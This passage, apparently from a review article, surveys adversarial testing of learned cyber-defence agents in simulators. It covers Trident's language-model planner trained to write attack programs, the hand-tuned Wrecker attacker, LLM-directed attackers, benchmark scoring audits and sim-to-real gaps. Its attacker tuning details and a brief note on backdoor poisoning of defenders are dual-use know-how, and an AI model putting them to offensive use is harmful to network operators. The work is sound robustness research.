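1. A parser reads the log of an earlier episode. It keeps every successful exploit, escalation and disruption and a random sample of the rest, and a language model condenses them into a summary.
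2. The planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and writes eight different plans.
3. A coding model turns each plan into a short Python program. If the program fails a quick check, the coding model gets up to three attempts to repair it.
4. Each program controls the attacker for one episode against a trained defender that no longer learns, and receives a score based on the log.
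5. The planner's weights change so that plans with above-average scores become more likely.

The size of the adjustment for plan i depends on

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

where rᵢ is the plan's score. If the scores average 12 with a standard deviation of 4, a plan that scored 20 has A = 2. The method, group relative policy optimisation, works much like PPO but compares each plan with the other seven instead of with a second network's estimate.

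Masukawa and colleagues trained only the planner, with a separate one for each defender, using logs from a collection of more than 13,000 recorded episodes. Twelve scripted attackers produced the CAGE 4 logs, and five produced the Cyberwheel logs.

In CAGE 4, an attack program earns 0.3 points each time it gains root access, 0.2 for a disruption, 0.1 for user-level access and 0.05 for a scan. It loses points for failed exploits and invalid actions, and it loses 5 points if it crashes and 10 for each attempt to read hidden information. The score doesn't include the defender's reward, but the correlation between the two in CAGE 4 was between −0.87 and −0.94, so a high score for the attacker usually meant a large loss for the defender.

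### What the program may see and change

In CAGE 4, the program modifies FiniteStateRedAgent, the competition's standard attacker. It can change the probability of each action at each stage of an attack on a host, how the attacker prioritises hosts when choosing its next target, and how the attacker processes its observations. The original script still carries out the actions, so the program cannot add new techniques. It also cannot alter the defender's alerts or look up which services are decoys.

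One published example gives a weight of 10 to hosts that Red has only found or scanned, 20 to those where it has user-level access, and 30 to those where it has root access. The script has two variants of each of these four states, so the eight weights add up to 140. The two for root access make up 60 of that, or 43%.

The Cyberwheel program has less freedom because it chooses only the next host to attack and otherwise follows a fixed sequence of attack stages. One such program stopped targeting a host after repeatedly finding no services there, which helped it avoid decoys.

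This behaviour emerged only after Masukawa and colleagues corrected the score. At first the attacker earned points for disrupting decoys, while the simulator rewarded the defender for fooling it, so both sides gained from the same useless attack. The correction subtracted half a point from the attacker's score for every contact with a decoy. To apply this penalty, the training system has to know which hosts are decoys, even though the attack program cannot check. An intruder would have that knowledge when practising on a private copy of the network, but not on somebody else's live network.

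Trident is thus a way to search for an adversarial policy. For each CAGE 4 defender, it used 2,400 practice episodes.

### Results against five defenders

Masukawa and colleagues attacked five defenders. Four were in CAGE 4: a copy of the graph-based KEEP that they had retrained, H-MARL Expert with its released weights, a second version of H-MARL called HMARL4, and a team of PPO agents that each learned from their own observations. The fifth was a PPO agent protecting 15 hosts in Cyberwheel. The table gives each defender's average return over three runs, with 500 episodes per run in CAGE 4 and 188 in Cyberwheel.

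| Defender | Standard script | PPO attacker | GPT-4o as planner | 7-billion planner, untrained | 7-billion planner, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −351 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −192 | −598 | −850 |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −845 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| PPO team | −171 | −262 | −324 | −436 | −1,717 |
| Cyberwheel's PPO agent | 4,575 | −66 | 1,919 | 2,108 | 36 |

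Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average loss of 628%, the mean of four percentages: 930% for KEEP, 541% for H-MARL Expert, 138% for HMARL4 and 903% for the PPO team. Each percentage is the defender's additional loss divided by its loss against the standard script, so the same additional loss gives a higher percentage for a defender that does well in the standard test. H-MARL Expert has a higher percentage than HMARL4, although it lost 717 additional points and HMARL4 lost 1,301. H-MARL Expert also had the best final score of the four. Dividing the four defenders' total additional loss by their total loss against the standard script would give an average loss of 376%.

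*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* reports that a team that never intervenes averages −6,593 against the standard script. KEEP's loss rose from 3% of that figure to 32%, and H-MARL Expert's from 2% to 13%. Both defenders failed seriously but still did much better than a team that does nothing.

The Cyberwheel result is on a different scale because the defender earns points when the attacker falls for decoys. An attacker could remove most of this reward just by avoiding decoys, so the drop from 4,575 to 36 does not measure how many real servers the attacker disrupted. Scores can also fall below zero, and the PPO attacker reached −66.

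The PPO attacker, which uses no language model, did slightly better than Trident on Cyberwheel. On CAGE 4, it increased the defenders' losses by an average of only 36%, and it did 626 points less damage to HMARL4 than the standard script did. The low figure for HMARL4 reflects a badly trained attacker and is not evidence that the defender is robust. The attacker probably learned badly because at every step it had to pick one of many combinations of action and host, and an invalid choice turned into Sleep. Learning is much easier on Cyberwheel's network of 15 hosts. Too little training was probably not the cause, as the PPO attacker trained for 4 million steps and Trident for 1.2 million.

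The untrained planner did more damage than the PPO attacker to all four CAGE 4 defenders. Part of Trident's advantage may therefore come from rewriting a working script instead of learning the basic steps of an intrusion from scratch. The comparison slightly favours the untrained models, because their averages leave out programs that crashed.

GPT-4o did less damage than the untrained planner on CAGE 4, although it is a much more capable model. Masukawa and colleagues suggest it did less because they had developed the prompts around the smaller model. None of these results shows what the best language models of late 2026 could do, because GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 family, which supplied all three of Trident's models, date from 2024.

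Trident did not find the most damaging attack on H-MARL Expert either. To test the value of repairing faulty programs, Masukawa and colleagues repeated the training with only one attempt at writing each program. The three runs lowered the defender's score to −646, −741 and −1,358. The researchers treat the last as an outlier, which is reasonable when judging how reliably the method trains. But one successful attack is enough to show that a defender is exploitable, and this one raises the lower bound on H-MARL Expert's exploitability from 717 points to 1,225.

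### Wrecker, an attacker written by hand

A person can also edit the script's probabilities and priorities. Rice, Park and Kwasinski did this for *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, their November 2026 audit of CAGE 4. They wrote an attacker called Wrecker in the format of Trident's plans, without a language model or automated search. Over 100 episodes, it lowered KEEP's score from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

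Wrecker has the same actions as the standard script but wastes fewer of them. In a subnet it has not yet explored, Wrecker exploits a scanned host with a probability of 80%, compared with 50% for the standard script. Its probability of escalating from user-level to root access is 90% instead of 50%. Once it has root access, it tries to disrupt the host 95% of the time instead of 50%.

It also returns to hosts it already controls. The standard script ignores its own progress when it picks the next host, so it may leave a machine it could disrupt and go off to scan another. Wrecker puts 64% of the weight on hosts where it has root access. Rice and colleagues varied this share to see how much it mattered:

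| Attacker | KEEP's average return |
|---|---|
| Standard script | −187 |
| Wrecker's probabilities, host chosen at random | −317 |
| The same, 4% of the weight on hosts with root access | −325 |
| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,116 |

The new probabilities alone make KEEP lose another 129 points, and the preference for captured hosts adds 799 to that loss. A weight of 4% has almost the same effect as choosing at random, which suggests that a random choice is seldom a host Red could disrupt.

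### What Wrecker implies

The standard attacker is evidently weak, so a good score against it is poor evidence that a defender can contain a determined intruder. Adding more scripts does not necessarily make the test harder. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight of the scripts that had produced Trident's training logs, and seven did less damage than the standard attacker. Several of the seven concentrate on one part of the network but are designed to move on from hosts they fully control, the opposite of what Wrecker does.

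*Trident* presents its planner's priorities and avoidance of decoys as behaviours that fixed scripts cannot represent, but Wrecker is a fixed script with similar priorities. One of the twelve scripts that produced the CAGE 4 logs also gives hosts with root access ten times the usual weight, so the planner may have learned this priority from its training data.

It is less clear how far the losses reflect flaws in the two defenders. Rice and colleagues did not train Wrecker against either of them, yet each lost about six times as many points as usual. Wrecker therefore seems more likely to be a stronger attacker in general than one that exploits a single policy's habits. Trident's attackers may be more specialised, because each trained against one defender. Running them against the other defenders would test this.

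A better defence against Wrecker is possible, at least with perfect information. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule that is given the identity of every compromised host and restores them, and it lost only 275 points. The rule ordered about 74 restorations per episode, and KEEP carried out about the same number. KEEP therefore made enough restorations, but apparently it often chose the wrong host or acted too late. Some of these errors are unavoidable because KEEP has to rely on unreliable alerts.

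Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker three times, but its average return improved by only 25 to 109 points, and it still lost more than 1,000. In CAGE 2, by contrast, a defender that Potteiger and colleagues retrained against a learned attacker recovered most of what it had lost to new attack techniques. The results are hard to compare because the scenarios and the training differ, but retraining is not a dependable remedy.

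The language model's contribution is also uncertain. Against H-MARL Expert, Trident's −850 and Wrecker's −843 are nearly equal, and five repeat evaluations of Wrecker gave scores between −855 and −916, all slightly worse for the defender than Trident's average. Against KEEP, Trident did almost twice as much damage as Wrecker, but Trident attacked the retrained copy and Wrecker attacked the released version. The two copies score about the same against the standard script, but they may not be equally vulnerable to other attackers. A fair comparison would require running both attackers against the same copy.

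Trident is still useful despite Wrecker's success. Rice and colleagues wrote their attacker after Trident had appeared, and its format may have shown them which settings to change. Training also made a large difference to Trident's planner, whose attack on KEEP went from −499 to −2,084. None of the baselines searches the same settings as Wrecker without a language model. A genetic algorithm like the one Miles reports for PrimAITE could vary the few dozen probabilities and priorities over the same number of episodes (2,400). If it did as much damage, the language model would be a convenience, and the advance would be the choice of settings to search.

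### Language models that direct the attack as it happens

Trident's planner runs before the episode begins. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, instead used a language model throughout the episode. The model set an objective, such as gaining access to a particular host, every 20 steps and whenever an action failed. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, then chose the individual actions.

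This attacker, using a small model of 1.7 billion parameters as its planner, compromised at least one host in all 200 episodes against H-MARL Expert. The best of 14 language models working alone did so in 30% of episodes. The reinforcement-learning policy alone never did, because it settled into repeating one discovery action. Its reward had been designed for the combined system, and Shaikh and colleagues did not adjust it for the policy working alone, so the 0% result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

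The 100% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the standard script must regularly compromise hosts too. Singh and colleagues' defenders made several useful recoveries per episode against it. Counting episodes with at least one compromise also does not measure how much damage followed, and the result cannot be compared with Trident's scores.

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a partly different team, measured success more strictly, as the share of episodes in which the attacker disrupted at least one host. It compared attackers made entirely of learned policies with attackers made entirely of language models. In both types, one part set objectives and the other chose actions. The table shows the best result for each type over 200 episodes.

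| Network | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, against H-MARL Expert | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts | 0% | 55.0% |

Every attacker in this study compromised a host in every episode, including one attacker that never disrupted anything, which confirms that the earlier measure was easy to meet. The reinforcement-learning result on CAGE 4 shows that the earlier 0% came from the training set-up.

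The two types failed at different stages. In CAGE 4, the best language-model attacker gained root access in 96% of episodes but used the Impact action successfully in only 15%. A pair of larger general-purpose models gained root access in every episode but succeeded with Impact in 2%. Wrecker's table of probabilities makes this last step almost automatic, and a program written in advance can do the same, but a model that chooses each action has to make the right decision every time. Some of the models' orders may also have had no effect, because CAGE 4 ignores orders to a busy agent.

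On the network of 1,010 hosts, the learned policies gained root access in at most 3.5% of episodes. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models suit large networks better because they have prior knowledge of privilege escalation. However, the larger network also lacked routes between its subnets, and the tests on it used longer episodes and a different defender, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. The missing routes cannot have stopped an attacker from escalating privileges on a host it already held. The choice of language model also mattered, as DeepHat, which was trained for security work, disrupted nothing in any of the three networks.

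In CAGE 4, Shaikh and colleagues also scrambled the objectives that the upper learned policy passed to the lower one. The lower policy still took exactly the same number of each action. It had learned to act without using those objectives, so the 78.5% is the result of the lower policy alone. Neither study ran the standard script for comparison, so it is unknown whether that policy disrupts H-MARL Expert's network more often than the script it would replace.

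## What a benchmark score measures: the audits of 2025 and 2026

Most of the results so far are differences between average scores in a simulator. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examined such averages and found that some of the points have little to do with how well a defender handles an intruder, and that chance can decide which of two close entries ranks higher.

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recorded the true state of every host while two of the top three CAGE 2 entries defended the network. The winner chose Remove for about 56% of its actions. Remove works only against an intruder with user-level access, and just 0.26% of the winner's actions were removals from hosts with such an intruder, or roughly one removal in 200. Useless removals don't show up in the score because they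 lose no points. Both entries also used Restore mostly on hosts where the intruder had only user-level access (65% to 70% of the time), although Remove would have worked there without the one-point penalty. Claypoole and colleagues could not reproduce the official scores exactly, but their results broadly agreed with them.

### Orders that never run but still lose points

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit by Rice, Park and Kwasinski, traced the lost points to their causes. They first checked that they could reproduce the published scores of the two reference defenders. Over four evaluations of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191.34 (published score −193.68) and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34 (published score −129.53).

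According to CAGE 4's documentation, agents should wait for one action to finish before starting another. Dudman and Bull had noticed that the simulator silently discards any order sent to a busy agent. At the end of the step, it still adds up the penalties for all the orders it received, including those it discarded. Restore is the only defensive action with such a penalty, a loss of one point that the documentation's reward tables leave out.

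In this invented sequence, one agent has to restore two hosts, which takes five steps each:

| Step | Order | What the simulator does | Points lost for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore host A | Starts restoring host A | 1 |
| 2 | Restore host B | Discards the order | 1 |
| 3 | Restore host B | Discards the order | 1 |
| 4 | Analyse host B | Discards the order | 0 |
| 5 | Restore host B | Discards the order and finishes host A | 1 |
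| 6 | Restore host B | Starts restoring host B | 1 |
| 7–10 | None | Finishes host B at step 10 | 0 |

The team loses five points for two restorations. If the agent had waited, it would have lost only two points and finished restoring host B at the same time. The problem is not visible in the official evaluation record, which lists only the actions that ran, shows discarded orders as Sleep, and omits the rewards for individual steps.

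An agent can avoid these losses only if it knows when it is busy. The observation described in the documentation does not include that information, so an agent that relies on it has to count the steps itself. KEEP and H-MARL both read a busy signal from elsewhere in the program. Rice and colleagues switched this check off and ran the same policies again:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average return with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
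| Average return without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Restore orders sent to busy agents per episode, without the check | 102.58 | 145.98 |
| Points lost for Restore orders per episode, with the check | 77.46 | 37.20 |

Without the check, H-MARL carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. It defended the network as well as before, but its score was 146 points lower. The gap between the two defenders' scores shrank from 50.89 points to 4.49.

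Even when the agents wait their turn, restore orders make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. KEEP restores more often, which explains about 40 of the 51 points between their scores. A penalty for disruptive actions is reasonable, and CAGE 2 has one too. In CAGE 4, though, the team already loses points when users cannot work during a restoration, so the extra point deducted for restoring arguably counts the same disruption twice.

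According to the audit, the maintainers of CAGE 4 consider discarded orders intended behaviour. In April 2024 the challenge's lead explained on the project's issue tracker that the simulator ignores additional actions while a Blue agent is executing one. In another thread, about missing Restore costs for agents the simulator controls itself, the maintainers wrote that they would probably leave the code unchanged and update the documentation. They argued that a change would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge.

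Rice and colleagues accept the waiting rule but object that the simulator gives no sign, either to the agent or to anyone reading its results, that the agent has broken it. Ignoring an order is a defensible way to model a busy defender, but penalising the agent for the ignored order is harder to justify. The auditors found no earlier report of this penalty, so the maintainers may never have considered it.

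### How discarded orders can distort an experiment

The auditors had made the mistake themselves while studying how much a supervisor could help a learned defender. They wrote a rule that took as input which hosts the intruder held and ordered those hosts restored. At first it sent orders even when the agent was busy, and only 60.5% of the orders ran on KEEP and 35.8% on H-MARL.

Against the stronger attacker, Wrecker, H-MARL seemed harder to direct than KEEP mostly because its agents were busy more often. The supervisor seemed to recover 48.7% of KEEP's additional loss but only 14.0% of H-MARL's, which the auditors attributed to H-MARL's hierarchical design. When the supervisor waited for agents to become idle, the figures rose to 67.3% and 58.7%, and most of the difference disappeared.

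A second conclusion also weakened. Under supervision, the hand-written defender that used decoys had scored 244 points worse than the one that did not, but the gap fell to 41 points when orders were properly timed.

Other work may have the same problem. The audit cites a language-model defender from Castro and colleagues (2025) that had no Sleep action. In one episode, about a fifth of its 499 recorded decisions were orders to analyse a host while a decoy was still starting. The simulator would have discarded any order that arrived before the decoy was ready.

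### How much of a score is chance

KEEP draws each action at random according to the probabilities its policy assigns, so it does not always take the most probable one. The official script fixes the random numbers used to generate the network but not those used to choose actions, so two runs of the same command give different scores.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 networks. Repeats of the same episode varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while differences between episodes had a standard deviation of 21.03. Variances add, so the policy's random choices and their consequences account for

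59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

of the variation in an episode's outcome. The 95% interval is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, and a few very variable episodes contribute much of the total. Without the five most variable ones the share is 72.0%.

The same two numbers give the uncertainty of a 100-episode average:

standard error = √(59.39² + 21.03²) / √100 ≈ 6.3 points

First and second place in the CAGE 4 competition were 4.65 points apart, at −113.81 and −118.46. If those entries vary as much as KEEP, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 8.9 points, almost twice the gap. With that much variation, each entry would have needed about 1,400 episodes for a gap of that size to exceed the usual 95% margin. Nobody outside the two teams can run those episodes, because neither team released its code. The CAGE 2 organisers reported their results better, giving 1,000 episodes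 per condition, a 95% confidence interval and the random seed.

The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences need more care, because two evaluations of the same KEEP policy on the same networks differed by as much as 14.9 points. The standard error rises to 32.4 points against Wrecker.

Studies also need to state how the policy picks its actions. When KEEP always took its highest-rated action instead of drawing one at random, its score fell from −187 to −552.

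### Training the same defender again

More evaluation episodes give a better estimate of how one trained policy performs, but not of what the training method usually produces. KEEP's released training program makes the method's usual results hard to determine. Its 25 training environments share one random seed, so the agent learns from a single network layout, and the program discards 20 of the 25 episodes it generates for each update.

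Rice and colleagues changed the program to use a new layout for every update and trained KEEP from scratch with three random seeds. After 2,000 updates, the three defenders averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The last score matches the released version's −191.34. The best and worst differ by 127 points, about two and a half times the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Depending on the seed, a group that trained KEEP only once could report either that it had reproduced the published result or that the result was greatly overstated.

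How long training runs can matter as much as the seed. In another experiment, the auditors trained KEEP with and without its busy check on four seeds, then scored both versions with the check on. After 100 updates, the version trained without the check was ahead on every seed, by 454 to 1,654 points, but from 200 updates onwards it was behind on all four.

Chance also affects attempts to harden a defender. The auditors continued training the released KEEP against a milder version of Wrecker, again with three seeds, and scored each resulting defender three times. One defender improved by an average of 70 points against that attacker, while the others got worse by 52 and 124. A single run could therefore have made the training look either successful or harmful. Three or four seeds are enough to show that one is inadequate, though too few to measure the spread precisely.

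### Five tables and a checklist

Rice and colleagues then read five published CAGE 4 tables: the competition leaderboard and the results in *Trident*, in *No One Architecture Fits All*, and for two newer defenders, *ACDZero* and *HC-MARL*. None includes everything a reader needs to compare its scores with others.

*HC-MARL*, for example, uses seven defenders where the standard scenario has five. It also compares its results with those of H-MARL Meta, although H-MARL Expert scores better. *ACDZero* reports that 61% of KEEP's recovery actions were correct, compared with 71% of its own, but does not define "correct". The auditors found that 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were correct if only those on hosts where the intruder was present counted, and 71.6% if an earlier unresolved alert was enough. KEEP can therefore score well below or slightly above *ACDZero*'s 71%, depending on the definition.

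The "±" after a score means different things in different tables. In *Trident*, KEEP's ±1.42 is the variation between three averages, each over 500 episodes. Other tables give the variation between single episodes, which for KEEP is 49 to 83 points.

The choice of reference defenders is also biased, because researchers compare their work with the defenders they can run, which are not necessarily the best. KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the competition, and none of the four teams above it released code or weights.

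The auditors ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to state:

- which weights and code produced it, and whether the weights are the released ones or come from retraining
- how the policy chose its actions, the seeds for the network and the policy, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures
- the scenario and scoring rule, including what counts as correct if the table reports precision
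- which attacker the defender faced
- whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions carried out, with the number of Restores of each kind

The last item applies only to simulators whose actions take time. The others resemble standards that reinforcement-learning researchers had already proposed for their own benchmarks.

### Eleven pitfalls in 66 papers

The weaknesses extend beyond one simulator. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, including intrusion detection, malware and network defence. They checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls and rated each pitfall as fully present, partly present or absent.

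| Pitfall | Papers with it fully | Partly | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 | 71.2% |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68.2% |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 | 60.6% |
| Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 | 59.1% |
| Changing conditions or opponents ignored | 23 | 13 | 54.5% |
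| Gains that may come from the set-up rather than the policy | 15 | 18 | 50.0% |
| No good reason for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 43.9% |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 40.9% |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 | 34.8% |
| Assumptions that cannot hold in practice | 10 | 9 | 28.8% |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 per paper including partial cases, or about 3.0 counting only full ones.

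Two reviewers judged each paper independently and agreed on 81.5% of their verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when reviewers always agree, was 0.712, usually described as substantial. The reviewers agreed least often (72.7%) about hidden information, which matters a great deal in network defence. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous, so the table is more likely to understate the problems than to exaggerate them.

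Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defence, and the review excluded systems with several learning agents. The percentages therefore describe learned security tools in general and are not error rates for work on CAGE 4.

Some of these pitfalls directly affect claims of robustness. A defender tested only against a fixed attacker may fail when the attacker changes. A single training run is not enough to distinguish a robust method from a lucky result. A defender can also look strong because the attacker's training stopped too early. Unrealistic assumptions about what either side can see or change affect whether an attack is possible. Gains can also come from the set-up, as with the extra information that H-MARL's defenders received. Missing training settings mainly make a claim harder to check.

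McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs per method, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims, with confidence intervals and a measure of the worst outcomes. They demonstrated several of the pitfalls in MiniCAGE. In one test, they trained PPO defenders 20 times with each of four groups of settings. Changing a single setting, such as the learning rate, led to very different results after 2.5 million steps. By then, two groups had levelled off and two were still improving.

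They also tested defenders against attackers they had not trained against:

| Trained against | Average against B-line | Average against Meander | Average against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that varied training reduces the damage from an unfamiliar attacker. It made the results more even, but the defenders trained against both attackers did worse against each one than the specialists trained against it alone. In the mixed test, they beat the B-line specialists by only 1.2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

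The most surprising result is how much defenders' scores depended on which side moved first within a step during training. Defenders trained with Blue moving first averaged −17.2 in that order but −72.7 when Red moved first. Those trained with Red moving first fell only from −15.8 to −21.0. In a random mixture of the two orders, they even did better than defenders trained on such a mixture (−18.3 compared with −24.6).

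Published accounts differ on whether Blue or Red normally moves first in CAGE 2. Claypoole and colleagues say Blue, Bates and colleagues say Red, and McFadden and colleagues say Blue in their main text but Red in an appendix. A researcher who uses the wrong order in a replication could get a score several times worse from the same policy.

### How the reward changes what a defender learns

A defender's score and behaviour both depend on its reward. Bates and colleagues compared the detailed rewards that most simulators use with sparse ones, which are zero except in a few situations. They trained PPO defenders 25 times for each reward and set-up, and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes. Scores under different rewards are not comparable, so they needed a separate measure.

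Their "ground truth" score is the number of compromised machines, counted at two moments in each step:

score at step t = max(number during the step, number at the end of the step)

Suppose Red holds two machines and takes a third, which Blue restores before the step ends. An ordinary simulator reports two compromised machines, but this score is 3. To measure risk, Bates and colleagues also averaged the worst 5% of results, a statistic called conditional value at risk.

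The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step and, for MiniCAGE, how often Red disrupted the operational server. Lower is better for both measures. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines and three orders of play.

| Reward used in training | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% | Disruptions per MiniCAGE episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
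| +1 when the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| +1 when safe, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Detailed reward with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

"Safe" means that no machine is compromised and, in MiniCAGE, that Red is still in the user subnet. The worst outcome in Yawning Titan is the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it is a disruption of the operational server.

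The reward that only punishes the worst outcome failed because the defender meets that outcome less often as it improves, and so has less to learn from. Rewarding a safe network avoids this problem, partly because each episode starts with the network safe or nearly so. In a test on ten machines, subtracting 1 from this reward at every step made little difference, which suggests that sparseness matters more than whether the reward is positive.

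Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default and say they lead to lower-risk policies. Sparse rewards have a large advantage in Yawning Titan, but some of the best-performing policies would be unacceptable on a working network. When Red moved first, defenders trained with either of the two best rewards restored a machine at all 100 steps, which nothing in those rewards discouraged. Defenders trained with the detailed reward restored about 81 times.

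In MiniCAGE, sparse rewards changed which machines defenders restored most often. Defenders rewarded for a safe network made 63 of their 66 restorations per episode on user machines and kept Red mostly in the first subnet. Those with the standard CAGE 2 reward made 57 of their 86 restorations on enterprise machines. Every attack has to start from the user subnet, but the standard reward gives defenders little reason to restore a user machine, since doing so loses as many points as leaving it compromised for ten steps.

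The claim of lower risk does not hold in MiniCAGE. Defenders trained with a sparse reward for a safe network did worse in the worst 5% of results and allowed about nine times as many disruptions as those trained with the standard reward. They also averaged −1.37 per step on the standard reward, compared with −0.99 for the defenders trained with it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the sparse-reward defenders had explored too little, which better training settings might correct. Their ground truth score also counts a user's machine and the operational server equally, which is itself a judgement about what matters.

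The standard-reward defenders were also a weak comparison. They averaged −0.99 per step, or about −99 over an episode, while Wolk and colleagues' tuned PPO agent averaged −17 against the same attacker in the original CAGE 2. Bates and colleagues did not tune their training settings, so their MiniCAGE results do not show that a sparse reward would improve a well-trained defender. Their measurements are more useful than their recommendation, because they used 25 training runs, randomised the move order and reported the worst cases separately, which lets a reader see where the conclusion fails.

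### What a robustness comparison has to state

The CAGE 4 checklist makes scores comparable, but a fully documented score against one script is still no evidence about an attacker that adapts. A comparison of robustness also has to state:

- what the attacker can see and change, how long it trained, and which frozen defender it trained against
- how well that attacker does against other defenders, so that readers can tell a robust defender from an incompetent attacker
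- the results of several training runs on each side, including the most damaging attack as well as the average
- each defender's score with and without the attack, with disruptions and restorations counted separately
- the order in which the two sides move
- for a defender that has been retrained, its score against a new attacker trained on the retrained version

The earlier claims that a particular defender fails badly meet this standard best. Wrecker increased KEEP's loss by 928 points, which is too much to be explained by the standard error of 32 points or by the charge for Restore orders, which was 6.6% of the total. The losses that Wolk and colleagues measured after swapping two servers are also too large to be chance. These results are for specific trained policies, and another policy trained with the same method might fail less badly.

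Q-Incept's large advantage over older backdoor attacks in CAGE 2 is also credible, because it was measured over five runs, the recommended minimum. The evidence that the backdoor leaves normal performance intact is much weaker, because scores varied widely even among unpoisoned defenders.

Small improvements and close rankings mostly fail the test, as do comparisons between scores from different papers. Claims that a defence works are even weaker, because neither Han and colleagues' inversion nor Potteiger and colleagues' adapted KEEP was tested against an attacker that responded to the new defence.

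## From simulator to operational network, 2021 to 2026

Even a carefully documented score measures a defender's performance only in a simulator. Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and government met online in November 2025 to discuss how to build better training environments. In April 2026, Hicks and colleagues published a framework based on the workshop. The framework divides the sim-to-real gap into two parts.

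The virtualisation gap is the difference between the machines, users and attackers in the simulated network and those in the real one. It would disappear if a defender could train on a working network with real users and intruders. The modelling gap comes from turning the network into a learning problem. Designers have to divide continuous activity into time steps and decide what the agent observes, what it can do and what earns a reward. They would have to make these choices even if the agent trained on a real network.

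### The network, its users and its attackers

Connections drop more often in real networks than in simulated ones. In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) moved an attack agent from a simulator to virtual machines, where some of its actions failed because the network was unreliable.

An alert can also arrive some time after the attack that causes it. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on eight virtual machines, some of which had a flaw that let an intruder gain root access by rewriting a scheduled script. No alert appears until the script next runs, so no defender can detect the attack before then. A simulator that raises the alert in the same step as the attack omits this delay.

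Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on 37 virtual machines in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. False alerts caused by simulated office workers more than doubled one learned defender's losses against one of the attackers.

The failure on the attacker's side had already appeared in CAGE 2. Five of Wolk and colleagues' six defenders lost more points to RandomMeander than to Meander, a stronger attacker, probably because none of the attackers they had trained against tried to retake a machine.

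### Time steps, observations, actions and rewards

Most simulators make the attacker and defender take turns. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, defenders trained to move first lost four times as many points when the attacker moved first. On a real network, intruders, users and defenders all act at once. Hicks and colleagues recommend avoiding turns where possible, and otherwise testing how much the order affects a policy.

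Observations can include information that no real sensor would supply, which the workshop's participants called "magic" observations. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory say that CybORG by default shows Blue every action Red takes. That slightly overstates what Blue sees in CAGE 2, where Potteiger and colleagues put the chance that an ordinary exploit triggers an alert at 95%, but few real defenders see that much. The Oak Ridge group made the detection rates adjustable and tried values they considered realistic but had not measured, such as 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. The rates affected how well the defenders did, so a defender trained with the wrong ones may fail on a real network.

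The same group objected that CybORG's defender has to learn from raw logs to recognise activity that existing tools already detect. They replaced its observations with the output of simulated detectors, each with its own probability of detecting an action. The defender did at least as well as before, but they ran this comparison with a perfect detector, so it does not show how the defender performs when alerts are missed.

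In CAGE 2, Blue cannot disconnect or patch a machine, though both are ordinary responses to an intrusion. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) adds both actions, along with one to reconnect the machine. Disconnecting a machine carries a penalty of 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on its importance, and does not remove the intruder. Each machine has a patch score p between 0 and 1, and Red's exploits and escalations fail with probability p. Patching raises p by 0.3, and each attack lowers it by 0.35.

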